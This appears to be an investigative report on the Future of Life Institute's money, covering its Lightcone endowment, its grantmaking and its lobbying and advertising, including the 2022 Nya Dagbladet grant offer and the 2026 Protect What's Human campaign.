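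At a 5% return after inflation, Lightcone's $174.4 million would earn $8.7 million in the first year. If Lightcone gave FLI $45.2 million each year, the amount it gave in 2025, rA/w would be 8.7/45.2, or about 0.193. The formula then gives −ln(0.807)/ln(1.05), which is 0.214/0.0488, or 4.4 years. Counting from the end of 2024, the money would run out in the spring of 2029. The rate of return has a modest effect, since the fund would last 3.9 years with no return and 5.1 years with a 10% return.

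Lightcone also funds other organisations. In 2024 it spent about $13 million on top of its grant to FLI. If that spending also continues, it will spend about $58.2 million a year in total.

The unidentified $185 million from 2022 matters much more than the rate of return. If all of it sits unspent in a donor-advised fund that FLI's directors advise, they have about $360 million to draw on. The table shows both cases with a 5% return.

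| Yearly spending | Lightcone's assets alone | With another $185 million |
|---|---|---|
| $21.1 million (grant to FLI in 2024) | 11 years | 39 years |
| $45.2 million (grant to FLI in 2025) | 4.4 years | 10.4 years |
| $58.2 million (2025 grant plus other grants) | 3.3 years | 7.6 years |

The second column of results is not a forecast or an upper limit, because the fund might have paid out most of its money by now, or grown well beyond $185 million if its advisers invested it in shares. Some of the $185 million went to ordinary grantees and was never available to FLI again. FLF's start-up money would add a little if FLF chose to share it.

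The spending figures are uncertain as well. FLI records a grant when it firmly commits the money, so some of the 2025 total may pay for several years of work at other organisations. If spending in 2025 was unusually high, the money will last longer than the lower rows suggest.

To pay $45.2 million a year forever at a 5% return, Lightcone would need about $904 million, which is more than Buterin's tokens were worth even on paper. With $174.4 million, it could pay out only $8.7 million a year forever, about half of what FLI spent in 2024. FLI's directors seem to have decided to spend most of the money within a few years. That makes sense if they expect the important decisions about AI to come soon, but other groups can't count on FLI for funding in the 2030s.

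### Investments in AI companies

Lightcone's return for 2022 lists types of investment but no company names. Publicly traded securities made up $129.5 million, or 88% of its assets. Another $6.5 million was in hedge funds and $11.6 million in "closely held equity", meaning stakes in businesses that do not trade on a stock exchange. The securities FLI donated were all publicly traded, so Lightcone seems to have bought the private stakes itself. Those stakes could equally be in AI start-ups, property or a private investment fund.

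The best clue comes from Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who sits on the boards of both FLI and Lightcone. Defending his Anthropic investment online, he said his policy was roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and that FLI's policy was similar. As a director he should know, but he named no companies or amounts, and he didn't make clear whether he meant stakes in AI developers or just shares in large technology companies.

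Lightcone's growth doesn't settle the matter. Its assets rose from $147.7 million at the end of 2022 to $174.4 million at the end of 2024, although it gave away about $46 million and got only $6.5 million from FLI. Unless someone else also donated, it must have gained about $66 million on its investments, or a little over 20% a year. The S&P 500 returned about 25% in each of those years, so an ordinary index fund would have earned that much. But such a fund would have put a lot of Lightcone's money into Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

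FLI refuses donations from big technology companies and from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. Owning their shares is different, because a shareholder owes the company nothing and a small shareholder has no influence over it. But it still creates a conflict of interest, since FLI campaigns for limits on AI development, and strict limits could reduce the value of the shares that fund the campaign. Tallinn argues that safety work needs more money if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI investments do best. This is a reasonable argument for a hedge, and the directors would not personally profit from Lightcone's gains. It would be more convincing if Lightcone published what it owns, so that outsiders could judge the size of the conflict.

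### Whether the arrangement is unusual

Nonprofits with large savings often put them in a separate legal entity. Many American public universities, for example, have a foundation that holds and invests their donations. Separation can protect the savings if someone sues the campaigning organisation, and it lets different people manage the investments. FLI says that the gift "helps to guarantee our independence", and keeping most of it out of FLI's own accounts may be part of how it does so. Separate management is less of an advantage here, since the people who manage the savings are mostly the people who spend them.

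FLI has also disclosed a good deal. The 2025 audit names Lightcone as the source of the $45.2 million, lists Aguirre's other boards and reports the payments to directors. FLI filed the audit with the German parliament's public register of lobbyists. FLI's and Lightcone's tax returns are also public. FLI reported that its board found no conflicts of interest in 2024.

The arrangement lacks transparency because an outsider has to piece it together from several organisations' filings. FLI's *Finances* page mentions Buterin and the endowment but not Lightcone, its assets or its board. ProPublica flags FLI's 2022 return for "conflict of interest transactions" without describing them. The flag may refer to the $187.6 million that FLI's directors granted that year to organisations they ran themselves, or to something minor, such as a payment to a director's relative.

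Money in donor-advised funds is even harder to trace. A sponsor such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation publishes one list of grants for all its funds, so outsiders cannot tell which grants an FLI director recommended. Lightcone's later grants include another $10.75 million to that sponsor. Public records may list a group that receives some of this money as a grantee of the community foundation, with no visible link to FLI or Buterin.

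## What the grants paid for

FLI's published grant lists show where some of the hard-to-trace money went. Its *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists 16 grants to outside groups, worth $8.6 million. FLI cannot have paid for most of them from its own accounts, because its *2024 FLI Audited Financials* reports $9.2 million in grants for 2023, and $6.5 million of that almost certainly went to Lightcone.

The annual report lists an "amount recommended" for each grant, a term used for donor-advised funds. In its *Request for Proposals on religious projects*, FLI told applicants that it might pay them through "one of its donor advised funds". FLI gave the Silicon Valley Community Foundation $10 million in 2021, and Lightcone gave it $10 million in 2022, which could have covered the whole 2023 list. So the list makes it more likely, but doesn't prove, that the roughly $180 million missing from FLI's 2022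 grants went into such a fund.

### Grants by purpose

The table combines FLI's lists with its tax returns and leaves out the founding transfers to Lightcone and FLF. A grant counts as traceable only if both its amount and its recipient are known. The yearly changes on Grantable, another grants database, help correct wrong dates on Kindora.

| Purpose | Years | Announced | Traceable grants | Main recipients |
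|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance and policy research | 2023–25 | | $6.8 million | International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Federation of American Scientists |
| Technical AI safety research | 2023–24 | | $5.0 million | FAR AI, Alignment Research Center, Redwood Research |
| Mixed grant through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation | 2024 | | $2.5 million | Encode, Tarbell, The Elders, nuclear war researchers |
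| Advocacy groups | 2021–24 | | $1.0 million | The Future Society, Center for Humane Technology |
| Education and visions of the future | 2023–24 | | $0.9 million | Foresight Institute, University of Chicago |
| Family and religious groups | 2025–26 | up to $1.5 million | $0.7 million | Institute for Family Studies, Faith Matters Foundation |
| Nuclear war research | 2022–24 | $3 million | $0.6 million | Universities, through CAF America |
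| Power concentration, including journalism | 2025 | | $0.4 million | Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Formation Research |
| AI existential safety programme and fellowships | since 2021 | $25 million | $0.2 million | PhD students and postdocs |
| **All outside groups** | | | **$18.1 million** | |
| Improve the News Foundation | 2021–23 | | $8.3 million | |
| Wise Ancestors | 2022, 2024 | | $1.3 million | |
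| Beneficial AI Foundation | | | none listed | |
| **Organisations run by FLI's leaders** | | | **$9.6 million** | |

The $25 million programme of 2021 was meant to run for several years and reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Its best-known part is the Vitalik Buterin fellowships, which give PhD students tuition, a stipend and a research fund, and are also open to postdocs. FLI chose three PhD fellows and one postdoc in 2023, and was still taking applications in the winter of 2025–26. Classes of that size could hardly use up $25 million, so FLI may have counted some of its grants to research groups towards the total. The $0.2 million in the table is a separate grant of $161,865 that FLI made in 2022 to Good Ventures for a machine learning fellowship, so a little of Buterin's money went through Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

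FLI announced the nuclear programme in 2022 and made ten grants, for research on urban fires, crops, food security and the ozone layer after a nuclear war. It promised the money over three years. The researchers have received more than the table shows, because the mixed grant of 2024 also included some of their funding.

In 2023, just over half of the $8.6 million went to technical research. FAR AI, which runs safety projects too large for universities, received $1,858,000. The Alignment Research Center received $1,401,000 for a team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research received $500,000. In 2024, FLI gave $6.3 million to US organisations, but the only clearly technical grant was $365,000 for work with a research centre at Berkeley. FLI also funded technical work in other ways. According to Siviq, it paid the company Mithril Security $1,452,708 that year for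 research on securing computer hardware, and only two of its US grants were larger. It also joined a Survival and Flourishing Fund round for hardware that could enforce rules on how AI chips are used.

Policy, advocacy and media groups received most of the rest. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a nonprofit that promotes research and tries to shape policy, received $3.45 million over two years, the most of any outside recipient. The Future Society received $120,000 in 2021 for advocacy on the European Union's AI Act and $365,000 in 2023 for general support. The Center for Humane Technology received $500,000, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about extinction from AI.

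The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* lists Encode, a youth advocacy group; The Elders, a group of senior world figures founded by Nelson Mandela; and Tarbell, which pays established journalists to investigate AI companies and harms from AI. All three shared the $2.5 million mixed grant, but the tax return does not list each one's share.

FLI then asked for proposals on how to stop AI from concentrating power, and made 13 grants. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists received $315,975, apparently under this programme, for articles on how AI developers gain political and military influence, according to Future of Life Institute's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025). In 2025 FLI also supported "Unmasking AI", which examines ties between large technology companies and governments. FLI is paying for journalism about companies it campaigns against, but states that it has no editorial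 control over the initiative's reporting.

The newest programme is for religious groups. In 2026 FLI chose 16 projects, run by Christian, Muslim, Jewish and Hindu groups on several continents, and planned to give each between $30,000 and $300,000.

### Grants to the leaders' own organisations

Tegmark founded the Improve the News Foundation, whose news site tries to separate the facts of a story from the competing narratives about it. FLI gave it $3.25 million in 2021, $2.95 million in 2022 and $2.1 million in 2023. The total, $8.3 million, is more than twice what any outside group is known to have received. The 2022 grant may be one reason ProPublica flags that year's return for conflict of interest transactions. FLI's 2024 return lists no further grant.

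In 2022 FLI gave $1,113,685 to the Biocomplexity Survival Alliance to launch Wise Ancestors, a conservation nonprofit with Aguirre on its board. Both organizations are based in the same California town. FLI gave another $169,000 in 2024 for "conservation of Earth's biodiversity". Buterin's gift was unrestricted, so FLI could spend it this way, but conserving species has little to do with AI, nuclear weapons or biotechnology.

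The Beneficial AI Foundation does not appear in FLI's lists of grants, but FLI has paid some of the foundation's bills. At the end of 2025, the foundation owed FLI $163,034 for payroll and other shared costs.

The leaders' organisations received about 35% of the traceable money. This probably overstates their share, because FLI paid them directly and named them on its tax returns but seems to have supported many outside groups through donor-advised funds. If all the unidentified 2025 grants went to outside groups, the share would fall to about 19%.

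### The $26.7 million of 2025

FLI's 2025 audit does not list the recipients of its grants. The latest FLI tax return on ProPublica is for 2024, so the best guide to the 2025 grants is FLI's website.

Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* highlights eight institutional grants. Three of FLI's pages on individual grants give amounts for 2025. *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) lists $1.95 million, *Institute for Family Studies* (2026) lists $550,000 for a project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI", and *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026) lists $174,000 for a Latter-day Saint initiative. These three grants make up 10% of the year's total. The Bulletin's grant and the $80,300 listed in FLI's *Formation Research* may also date from 2025, and including them brings the identified amount to $3.1 million.

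The other five highlighted grants went to these projects:

- "Unmasking AI"
- CARMA, which researches how to lower the risks of advanced AI
- the Foresight Institute, for a programme on hopeful visions of the future
- HITRECORD, which makes film and television projects, for digital content about AI safety
- the Talos Fellowship, which helps people start careers in European AI policy

Even on generous assumptions, about $10 million is unexplained. If each of those five grants matched the largest known one, they would add $9.75 million. If all 13 grants on power concentration were as large as the Bulletin's and dated from 2025, they would add another $4.1 million. Some of the remaining money probably went to another open call, on involving more groups in decisions about AI, and some to institutional grants that FLI chose not to highlight. FLI could also have put money into a donor-advised fund,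 in which case the final recipients may have received less than $26.7 million so far.

The 2025 audit shows that FLI owed grantees only $43,000 at the end of the year, so the total includes almost no promises of later payment, although grantees may spend the money over several years. The audit's section on related organisations mentions no grants from FLI to any of them. Auditors normally expect large payments of that kind to appear there, so most of the $26.7 million probably didn't go to the leaders' own projects.

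### How FLI chooses

FLI does not accept unsolicited requests, according to Future of Life Institute's *Grantmaking work*, but applicants can respond to open calls, enter contests or apply for fellowships. FLI also pays partners to work on its own projects, such as films about autonomous weapons. FLI describes the open calls in much more detail than the institutional grants, which include many of the largest.

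According to Granted AI, a site that lists grants, applicants to the 2025 call on involving more groups in AI decisions first sent a letter of intent with three 200-word statements, one each on the project, its likely impact and the applicant's record. FLI then invited some applicants to submit full proposals. In the religious programme, applicants sent full proposals of up to eight pages, which outside experts reviewed confidentially. FLI allowed projects of up to three years but awarded only the first year's money at the start. It barred grantees from spending the money on lobbying or political candidates.

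Religious applicants also had to name "red lines" that AI developers must not cross. FLI let each group choose its own, but one of the examples it gave was an evangelical letter opposing "autonomous smarter-than-human machines". Groups that wanted AI development to continue without such limits would presumably not have applied. The requirement makes sense for a campaigning organisation, but it also puts pressure on grantees, though of a different kind from what Moskovitz's grantees describe.

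Outside reviewers advise FLI on grants, and FLI makes the final decision. In early 2023 its grants team had three members, including Tegmark. FLI described its seven-step grant process in its *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) because the order of the steps had just caused a scandal. FLI receives a proposal, vets it, provisionally decides to fund it, tells the applicant, checks the applicant further, offers a contract and pays.

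### The offer to Nya Dagbladet

In August 2022 Tegmark signed a letter of intent promising $100,000 to a foundation that the Swedish online newspaper Nya Dagbladet was setting up to support "independent journalism". FLI would pay once the foundation had registered. Everyone on the foundation's board was a senior editor at the paper.

Nya Dagbladet promotes "ethnopluralism", the doctrine that ethnic groups should live in separate territories. On Holocaust Remembrance Day in 2020, its editor-in-chief, Markus Andersson, published an editorial disputing that six million Jews were killed. Before the 2022 election, another editor urged readers to vote for the Nordic Resistance Movement, a violent neo-Nazi group.

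The letter became public because Andersson used it when trying to register the foundation. An official in Dalarna County doubted that the foundation's starting capital, about $9,500, was enough. In early September Andersson replied that an American foundation had "approved an application of 100 000 dollars". The county refused to count money that had not arrived, but it registered the foundation on 20 October after other changes. FLI says it told the foundation in November that there would be no grant.

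Expo, a Swedish anti-racist magazine, found the letter in the county's files and wrote to Tegmark in mid-December. He replied, "We have not approved grants to any person or organization in Scandinavia." When Expo sent him the letter with his signature, he stopped answering. Aguirre confirmed that FLI had paid nothing and did not plan to, and referred further questions to Tegmark. Just before Christmas, FLI's lawyers wrote that FLI and its board had made the decision before Expo got in touch. FLI later explained that Tegmark's mother had died on the day of Expo's first message, and that two other directors had been on leave or travelling.

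Expo published its article on 13 January 2023. Tegmark's first public reply made matters worse. In a statement on the EA Forum, the Future of Life Institute complained about a "clickbait title" and disputed the label "pro-Nazi", noting that the Swedish state had given the newspaper $30,000 in 2021. But FLI's own checks had found an endorsement of ethnopluralism, which it later called "blatantly inconsistent" with its values. On 16 January it added that it found Nazi and pro-Nazi groups "despicable" and regretted not understanding the newspaper sooner.

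Two days later FLI published a fuller account, saying it had believed Nya Dagbladet was a small, anti-establishment, right-wing paper and one of the few in Sweden to oppose stationing nuclear weapons there. Tegmark's brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, had written for the paper, and its website linked to his podcast. FLI denied nepotism, saying that Shapiro had written for free and that the proposal requested no money for him.

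FLI's main defence is that its checks worked, since it rejected the proposal a month before any journalist called and paid nothing. Nothing in the filings or Expo's account contradicts this, though only FLI's word supports the November date. But the defence does not explain why Tegmark signed a letter promising the grant before the serious checks began. The letter made payment depend on registration, and the recipient understandably treated the grant as approved. The editor's Holocaust editorial had been online for more than two years, so a search of the paper's website could have found it.

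FLI promised more internal review and, in some cases, outside review. It also promised to ask unfamiliar organisations for more information about their staff and history before moving to the later steps. It is unclear from this promise whether FLI still sends letters of intent before finishing its checks.

Some people on the EA Forum had quickly assumed the worst. In a discussion under the Future of Life Institute's answers, Shakeel Hashim, then head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, apologised for calling so hastily for an explanation. He still found it worrying that the proposal had got so far without anyone raising an alarm. Others worried about damage to effective altruism, the same objection Moskovitz had to bolder funders. The damage seems to have been limited to FLI, as neither Expo nor VICE World News mentioned the movement or any other AI safety group.

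In early 2023, both outlets put Elon Musk in their headlines. Musk had given FLI $10 million in 2015 and $4 million in 2021, together about 2% of the recorded value of Buterin's gift. Tegmark said that Musk had no part in grant decisions and that none of his money would have gone to the paper. Almost everything FLI owned in 2022 came from Buterin, so the $100,000 would in effect have been his, though he had no role in the offer either. VICE mentioned Buterin but reported that he had given FLI $25 million, which was the size of the grant programme.

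### What is known of results

There seems to be no independent evaluation of FLI's grants since 2021, either as a whole or for any single programme. The closest thing is Open Philanthropy's commentary on the 2015 competition, which predates Buterin's donation. FLI writes that its grants have led to "entirely new organisations and workstreams", but this is its own account of its work.

A few results are specific enough to check. FLI's support let the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge fund a director's post for five years, and the historian Matthew Connelly was due to start in July 2023. The centre reported that it could not have recruited a director of that quality without FLI. FLI also funded a database of political deepfakes at Purdue University. The testing team at the Alignment Research Center became METR, an independent organisation that evaluates leading AI models.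 METR's later work is prominent, but it is not enough to judge how much difference FLI's $1.4 million made, or whether another donor would have paid instead.

The Buterin fellowships would be among the easiest programmes to evaluate, because former fellows' jobs and publications are mostly public and FLI could compare them with those of applicants it narrowly turned down. The grants for advocacy, media and religious outreach are harder to judge, because many other groups are also trying to change public opinion and laws, and most of the grants are less than two years old.

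## Lobbying, advertising and public campaigns

FLI also campaigns in its own name, but how much it can spend on this depends more on its tax status than on its wealth. As a 501(c)(3), it has a lobbying limit that is low for an organisation of its size, and it may not spend anything on supporting or opposing candidates for office.

### The limit on lobbying

Charities can choose between two rules. Under the default rule, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of what a charity does, and nobody has ever fixed a percentage. A charity that wants a clearer limit files a short form and comes under section 501(h) of the tax code. The limit then depends on how much the charity spends on its mission in a year:

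- 20% of the first $500,000
- 15% of the next $500,000
- 10% of the next $500,000
- 5% of everything above that, until the limit reaches $1 million

The first three bands allow $100,000, $75,000 and $50,000, a total of $225,000. Reaching $1 million takes another $775,000, which at 5% requires $15.5 million of further spending. The limit therefore stops rising once a charity spends $17 million a year.

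Grassroots lobbying means urging the public to press lawmakers about a bill. A charity may spend only a quarter of its total lobbying allowance on this, so at most $250,000 a year. The table applies the scale to FLI, assuming it has filed the form.

| Year | FLI's spending | Limit on all lobbying | Limit on grassroots lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.47 million | $94,000 | $23,500 |
| 2023 | $16.3 million | $965,000 | $241,250 |
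| 2024 | $17.4 million | $1 million | $250,000 |
| 2025 | $46.2 million | $1 million | $250,000 |

Buterin's donation raised FLI's lobbying allowance about tenfold, but the allowance reached its maximum in 2024. FLI spent $28.8 million more in 2025, and its allowance did not increase.

A charity that exceeds the limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, and it can lose its tax exemption if its spending over four years exceeds the limit by more than half. Setting up more charities does not help much, because charities share one limit if their boards overlap enough for one to control the other's position on legislation. FLI and Lightcone probably share a limit because they have three directors in common.

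### Campaigning that is not lobbying

The tax definition of lobbying is narrow. A charity lobbies directly when it gives lawmakers or their staff its view on specific legislation. A message to the public normally counts only if it refers to specific legislation, takes a side and urges people to act, for instance by phoning their senator. An advert that leaves out any of these is usually general education, on which a charity may spend without limit. Some mass-media adverts that run just before a vote on a well-known bill are an exception.

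A charity's research can reach a conclusion about a bill without counting as lobbying, as long as it sets out the facts fairly and doesn't directly tell readers to contact lawmakers. Testimony that a legislative committee requests in writing is also exempt. Talks with regulators, governors or the White House about rules and executive orders don't count either, because those are not legislation. Foreign laws generally count as legislation, so work on EU or German laws may use up part of FLI's lobbying allowance.

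### What FLI has disclosed

FLI reported spending $180,000 on federal lobbying in 2023. Congress Wiki, a site that compiles lobbying disclosures, puts the total at about $450,000 through March 2026 and lists only one firm, the law firm Dentons. FLI has since averaged about $120,000 a year if that total includes the $180,000, or possibly as much as $200,000 if it doesn't. The total probably excludes pay for FLI's own policy staff.

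FLI spends more in Brussels. Longterm Wiki, which checked FLI's entry in the EU transparency register, puts its 2024 spending there at €446,619. This covers staff salaries and the consultancy Dentons Global Advisors. FLI declared six lobbyists, equivalent to 3.25 full-time jobs.

Organisations in the German parliament's lobbying register report their spending in ranges. FLI declared €20,001 to €30,000 for 2022, according to its entry in the register (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2023). In the February 2026 version of the entry, it declared €40,001 to €50,000 for 2024 and 0.08 of a full-time job, or about four weeks of one person's work. In the June 2026 version, it declared no spending or staff time for 2025.

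| Year | Washington | Brussels | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | | | €20,001–30,000 |
| 2023 | $180,000 | | |
| 2024 | $120,000–200,000 (average) | €446,619 | €40,001–50,000 |
| 2025 | $120,000–200,000 (average) | | €0 |

The zero for 2025 is odd because an outside firm registered in Berlin that year to work for FLI on autonomous weapons, according to Lobbyregister (2025). Its job was to follow the German debate and arrange meetings with members of parliament and ministry staff. FLI wants Germany to start negotiations on a treaty that would ban weapons operating outside meaningful human control. A sister organisation may have paid the firm, or FLI may have filled in the form incorrectly.

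FLI's lobbying spending in the three capitals totaled roughly $650,000 to $730,000 in 2024. Each register defines lobbying differently, so this total is only a rough guide to what counts as lobbying under US tax law, but FLI seems to have been below its legal limit without room to spend much more.

Technology companies have no such limit. Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, Amazon $17.89 million and Alphabet $13.10 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The most FLI can legally spend on lobbying is less than a twenty-fifth of what Meta spent.

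### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

FLI's best claim to have influenced a law concerns the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's April 2021 draft classified AI systems by their use. A system for screening job applicants, for example, counted as high-risk, and its provider would have had to meet strict requirements.

The draft EU AI Act regulated AI systems by their intended use, so it barely touched the companies that develop general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, which have no single use. A small firm that built a hiring tool on someone else's model would have been responsible for the tool, even though only the model's developer could fix faults in the model. FLI argued that the law should cover the models too. Its entry in the German lobbying register gave its aim as "the regulation of general-purpose AI models" (Lobbyregister's *EU-KI-Gesetz*, 2024).

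Slovenia, which chaired the negotiations between member states in late 2021, added the first provisions on general-purpose systems. Two years later, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for general-purpose models with self-regulation, but the final law kept binding rules. All developers of these models must document them, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

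The law covered general-purpose models, as FLI had been urging since well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Future Society, one of FLI's grantees, was active in the same debate. But once ChatGPT had made these models famous, lawmakers had their own reasons to regulate them. FLI deserves some credit for helping to raise the subject early, but it is much harder to show that the law would have left these models out without FLI.

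The institute then turned to the code of practice, a document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. It wanted the code to require tests by qualified, independent outsiders, according to Lobbyregister's 2025 entry on the code. The final code asks developers of the most powerful models to bring in outside evaluators. They can skip this if a model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if they cannot find a suitable evaluator.

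FLI also runs a website that explains the AI Act and reports on changes to it. The site is influential without being lobbying, because officials, companies and journalists need a readable guide to a long law. FLI writes there that it "works closely with leading AI developers" to prepare its policy positions. The tone of its later American advertising was very different.

### State bills and federal preemption

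In the United States, where Congress has passed no comparable law, FLI has worked mostly on state bills. In 2024 it backed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. FLI's *Protect what's human* describes thousands of people posting their stories and signing open letters in support. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

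State laws matter less if the federal government can override them, which is called preemption. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. FLI opposed the ban, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. FLI's part was probably not decisive, since the margin was so large and many governors and state attorneys general from both parties also opposed the ban. In December President Trump returned to the idea, signing an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

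Early in 2026 the dispute reached Utah, where a bill, HB 286, would have made large AI developers publish plans for handling risks such as chatbots encouraging self-harm. The White House said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. *DoW vs. Anthropic*, a monthly newsletter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), called the bill "relatively mild" and asked what state law the administration would ever accept. Jason Van Beek of FLI and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, which receives grants from FLI, wrote an opinion piece against the White House's position.

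The newsletter cited polling in which about 90% of both Trump and Harris voters wanted Congress to put child safety ahead of the technology industry's growth. Few people would choose industry growth over child safety when asked, so the result shows that child safety is popular, but not how many voters would back this bill or object to a federal override.

FLI has had a warmer reception in Florida. Tegmark joined Governor Ron DeSantis at a public discussion of AI policy, and in March 2026 DeSantis told state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI. Because the work came from a governor's instructions and not a bill, FLI could probably do it without using its lobbying allowance.

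### From the pause letter to paid advertising

FLI's most famous campaign was an open letter, published on 22 March 2023, that asked all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed (FLI's website gives both "33,000+" and 31,810). No leading lab paused, but the letter got newspapers and parliaments to discuss the danger of advanced AI. That October Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, invited FLI to give selected senators its views on regulation.

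The Future of Life Institute (FLI) kept using open letters, which get attention mostly through their signatories, for later coalition statements, but it also began to pay for attention. Its 2025 audit lists $5.79 million for marketing and communications, compared with $5.02 million for payroll. Marketing and communications was FLI's largest expense apart from grants, at about 30% of non-grant spending. Buterin later objected to FLI's political turn.

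The audit does not break down the marketing total. If FLI uses the sliding scale, the total cannot all have been grassroots lobbying, because it is 23 times the limit. It also excludes the cost of broadcasting FLI's best-known advertising campaign, which started in February 2026. FLI records advertising costs when it incurs them, so the 2025 figure could include at most the cost of making those adverts.

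### Protect What's Human

FLI launched its Protect What's Human campaign on 9 February 2026 in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) reported that FLI "could spend up to $8 million", starting with a six- or seven-figure sum in each state. News reports called it an $8 million campaign, but that figure was the maximum, and FLI has not published a final total.

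Cardinal & Pine (2026) reported that the North Carolina share was $1.2 million for television, streaming and online adverts. That is about 11 cents per resident.

The two main adverts, "Hands" and "Wisdom", each last a minute. They show children riding bikes and playing guitar, farmers touching wheat and carpenters cutting wood. "Hands" argues that Americans have always had tools, but the tools never replaced the people who used them. It closes with the words "Protect what's human, regulate AI" (Combs, 2026, *'Protect what's human'*). "Wisdom" asks whether children will still grow up with human friends, teachers and first dates, and says that machines cannot raise children. Megan Garcia, who sued Google and the chatbot company Character.ai after her son's suicide, endorsed the campaign.

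None of these descriptions mentions extinction, the risk FLI's $25 million research programme was meant to reduce. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on relationships. FLI's adverts are about those two concerns.

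This is normal practice in advertising, and FLI does not hide its other views. Aguirre told Cardinal & Pine that AI was "coming in like a freight train" and that people had a year or two to get control of it. He wanted outside safety tests before companies release AI systems, much as drug companies must test medicines. FLI goes further on its website, where it writes, "We must stop the development of superhuman AI."

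People who support the adverts do not necessarily support these demands. Someone who dislikes chatbots for children may have no opinion about stopping superhuman AI. A state legislature could satisfy many viewers with rules on AI companions without restricting the development of the most powerful models. FLI may reasonably think that a first law makes a stronger one easier to pass, but lawmakers may pass only the popular part.

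There seems to be no published measurement of the campaign's effects. Hardin wrote that large majorities in all five states already strongly supported regulating AI, so the adverts had little room to change people's minds. They could still have made voters care more about the issue, or made lawmakers notice that voters cared. FLI could have tested this by polling before and after the campaign in the five states and in similar states without the adverts.

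The adverts also came close to two legal boundaries. FLI chose the states partly because several of them were considering AI bills, and it spent $1.2 million in North Carolina alone, almost five times what a charity may spend on grassroots lobbying nationally. But the slogan "regulate AI" does not refer to a specific bill, so the adverts probably count as general education rather than lobbying.

All five states were also due to elect a senator in November, and in four of them the incumbent was retiring. FLI did not give the Senate races as a reason for choosing these states, but Hardin complained that ordinary people's views were missing from "the 2026 election conversation" and promised to show where policymakers disagreed with their constituents. A 501(c)(3) may make such statements during an election year as long as it does not favour or oppose a candidate.

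### Whether the money reaches elections

FLI has a sister organisation, Future of Life Action and Research, whose name suggests a more political role. Advocacy groups often use the word "Action" in the name of a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can do some election work. The 2025 audit lists the organisation among the nonprofits that have Aguirre on their boards, but does not give its tax category.

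Judging by FLI's accounts, the organisation was barely active at the end of 2025. It owed FLI only $2,883 for shared costs, and the audit lists no grant to it.

If Future of Life Action and Research is a 501(c)(4), FLI still could not use it to get around the rules. A charity may pay a 501(c)(4) for charitable work, but not for supporting candidates. If FLI gave it money for general use, its lobbying would count against FLI's own limit. The same restrictions apply to Lightcone, as long as it remains a charity. Future of Life Action and Research would therefore have to get most of its political money from other donors.

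FLI's accounts show no money going to elections. The audit describes all $26.7 million of its 2025 grants as going to charitable organisations, and FLI could lose its tax exemption for giving to a super PAC. People connected with FLI can still donate their own money, and some of the groups they might choose do not name their donors.

One such group is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that supports AI regulation. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised it for passing at least $5.5 million to super PACs while keeping the original donors anonymous, and called this ironic because the group campaigns for AI companies to be more transparent. Outsiders therefore cannot rule out that FLI's directors or supporters donated personally, but the anonymity is not evidence that they did.

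### The super PACs

The fight over AI in the 2026 midterm elections was mainly between organisations not bound by FLI's limits. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised $125 million in 2025. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that the network had raised more than $140 million by October 2026. Leading the Future says it supports federal regulation, while its critics see it as the industry's way of preventing strict rules. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation that autumn after pressure from technology workers.

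Public First Action is its main opponent. It had raised more than $80 million by 30 June 2026, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Anthropic gave $20 million of the total. The group works with one super PAC for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both.

| | Amount | Period | May support candidates |
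|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | over $140 million raised | by October 2026 | Yes |
| Public First Action | over $80 million raised | by June 2026 | Yes |
| Protect What's Human (FLI) | up to $8 million | 2026 | No |
| Marketing and communications (FLI) | $5.8 million | 2025 | No |

Lightcone had $174.4 million at the end of 2024, more than either network had raised. The people who run FLI thus nominally had the largest fund in AI politics, but the law barred them from using it in the contest the two networks were created for. The largest known donor on the pro-regulation side was an AI company. In *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*, White describes the contest as partly a commercial fight between OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that Anthropic's safety proposals often hurt competitors more than they protect the public. FLI is less open to that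 accusation because it takes no donations from AI developers, though Lightcone may own shares in some of them.

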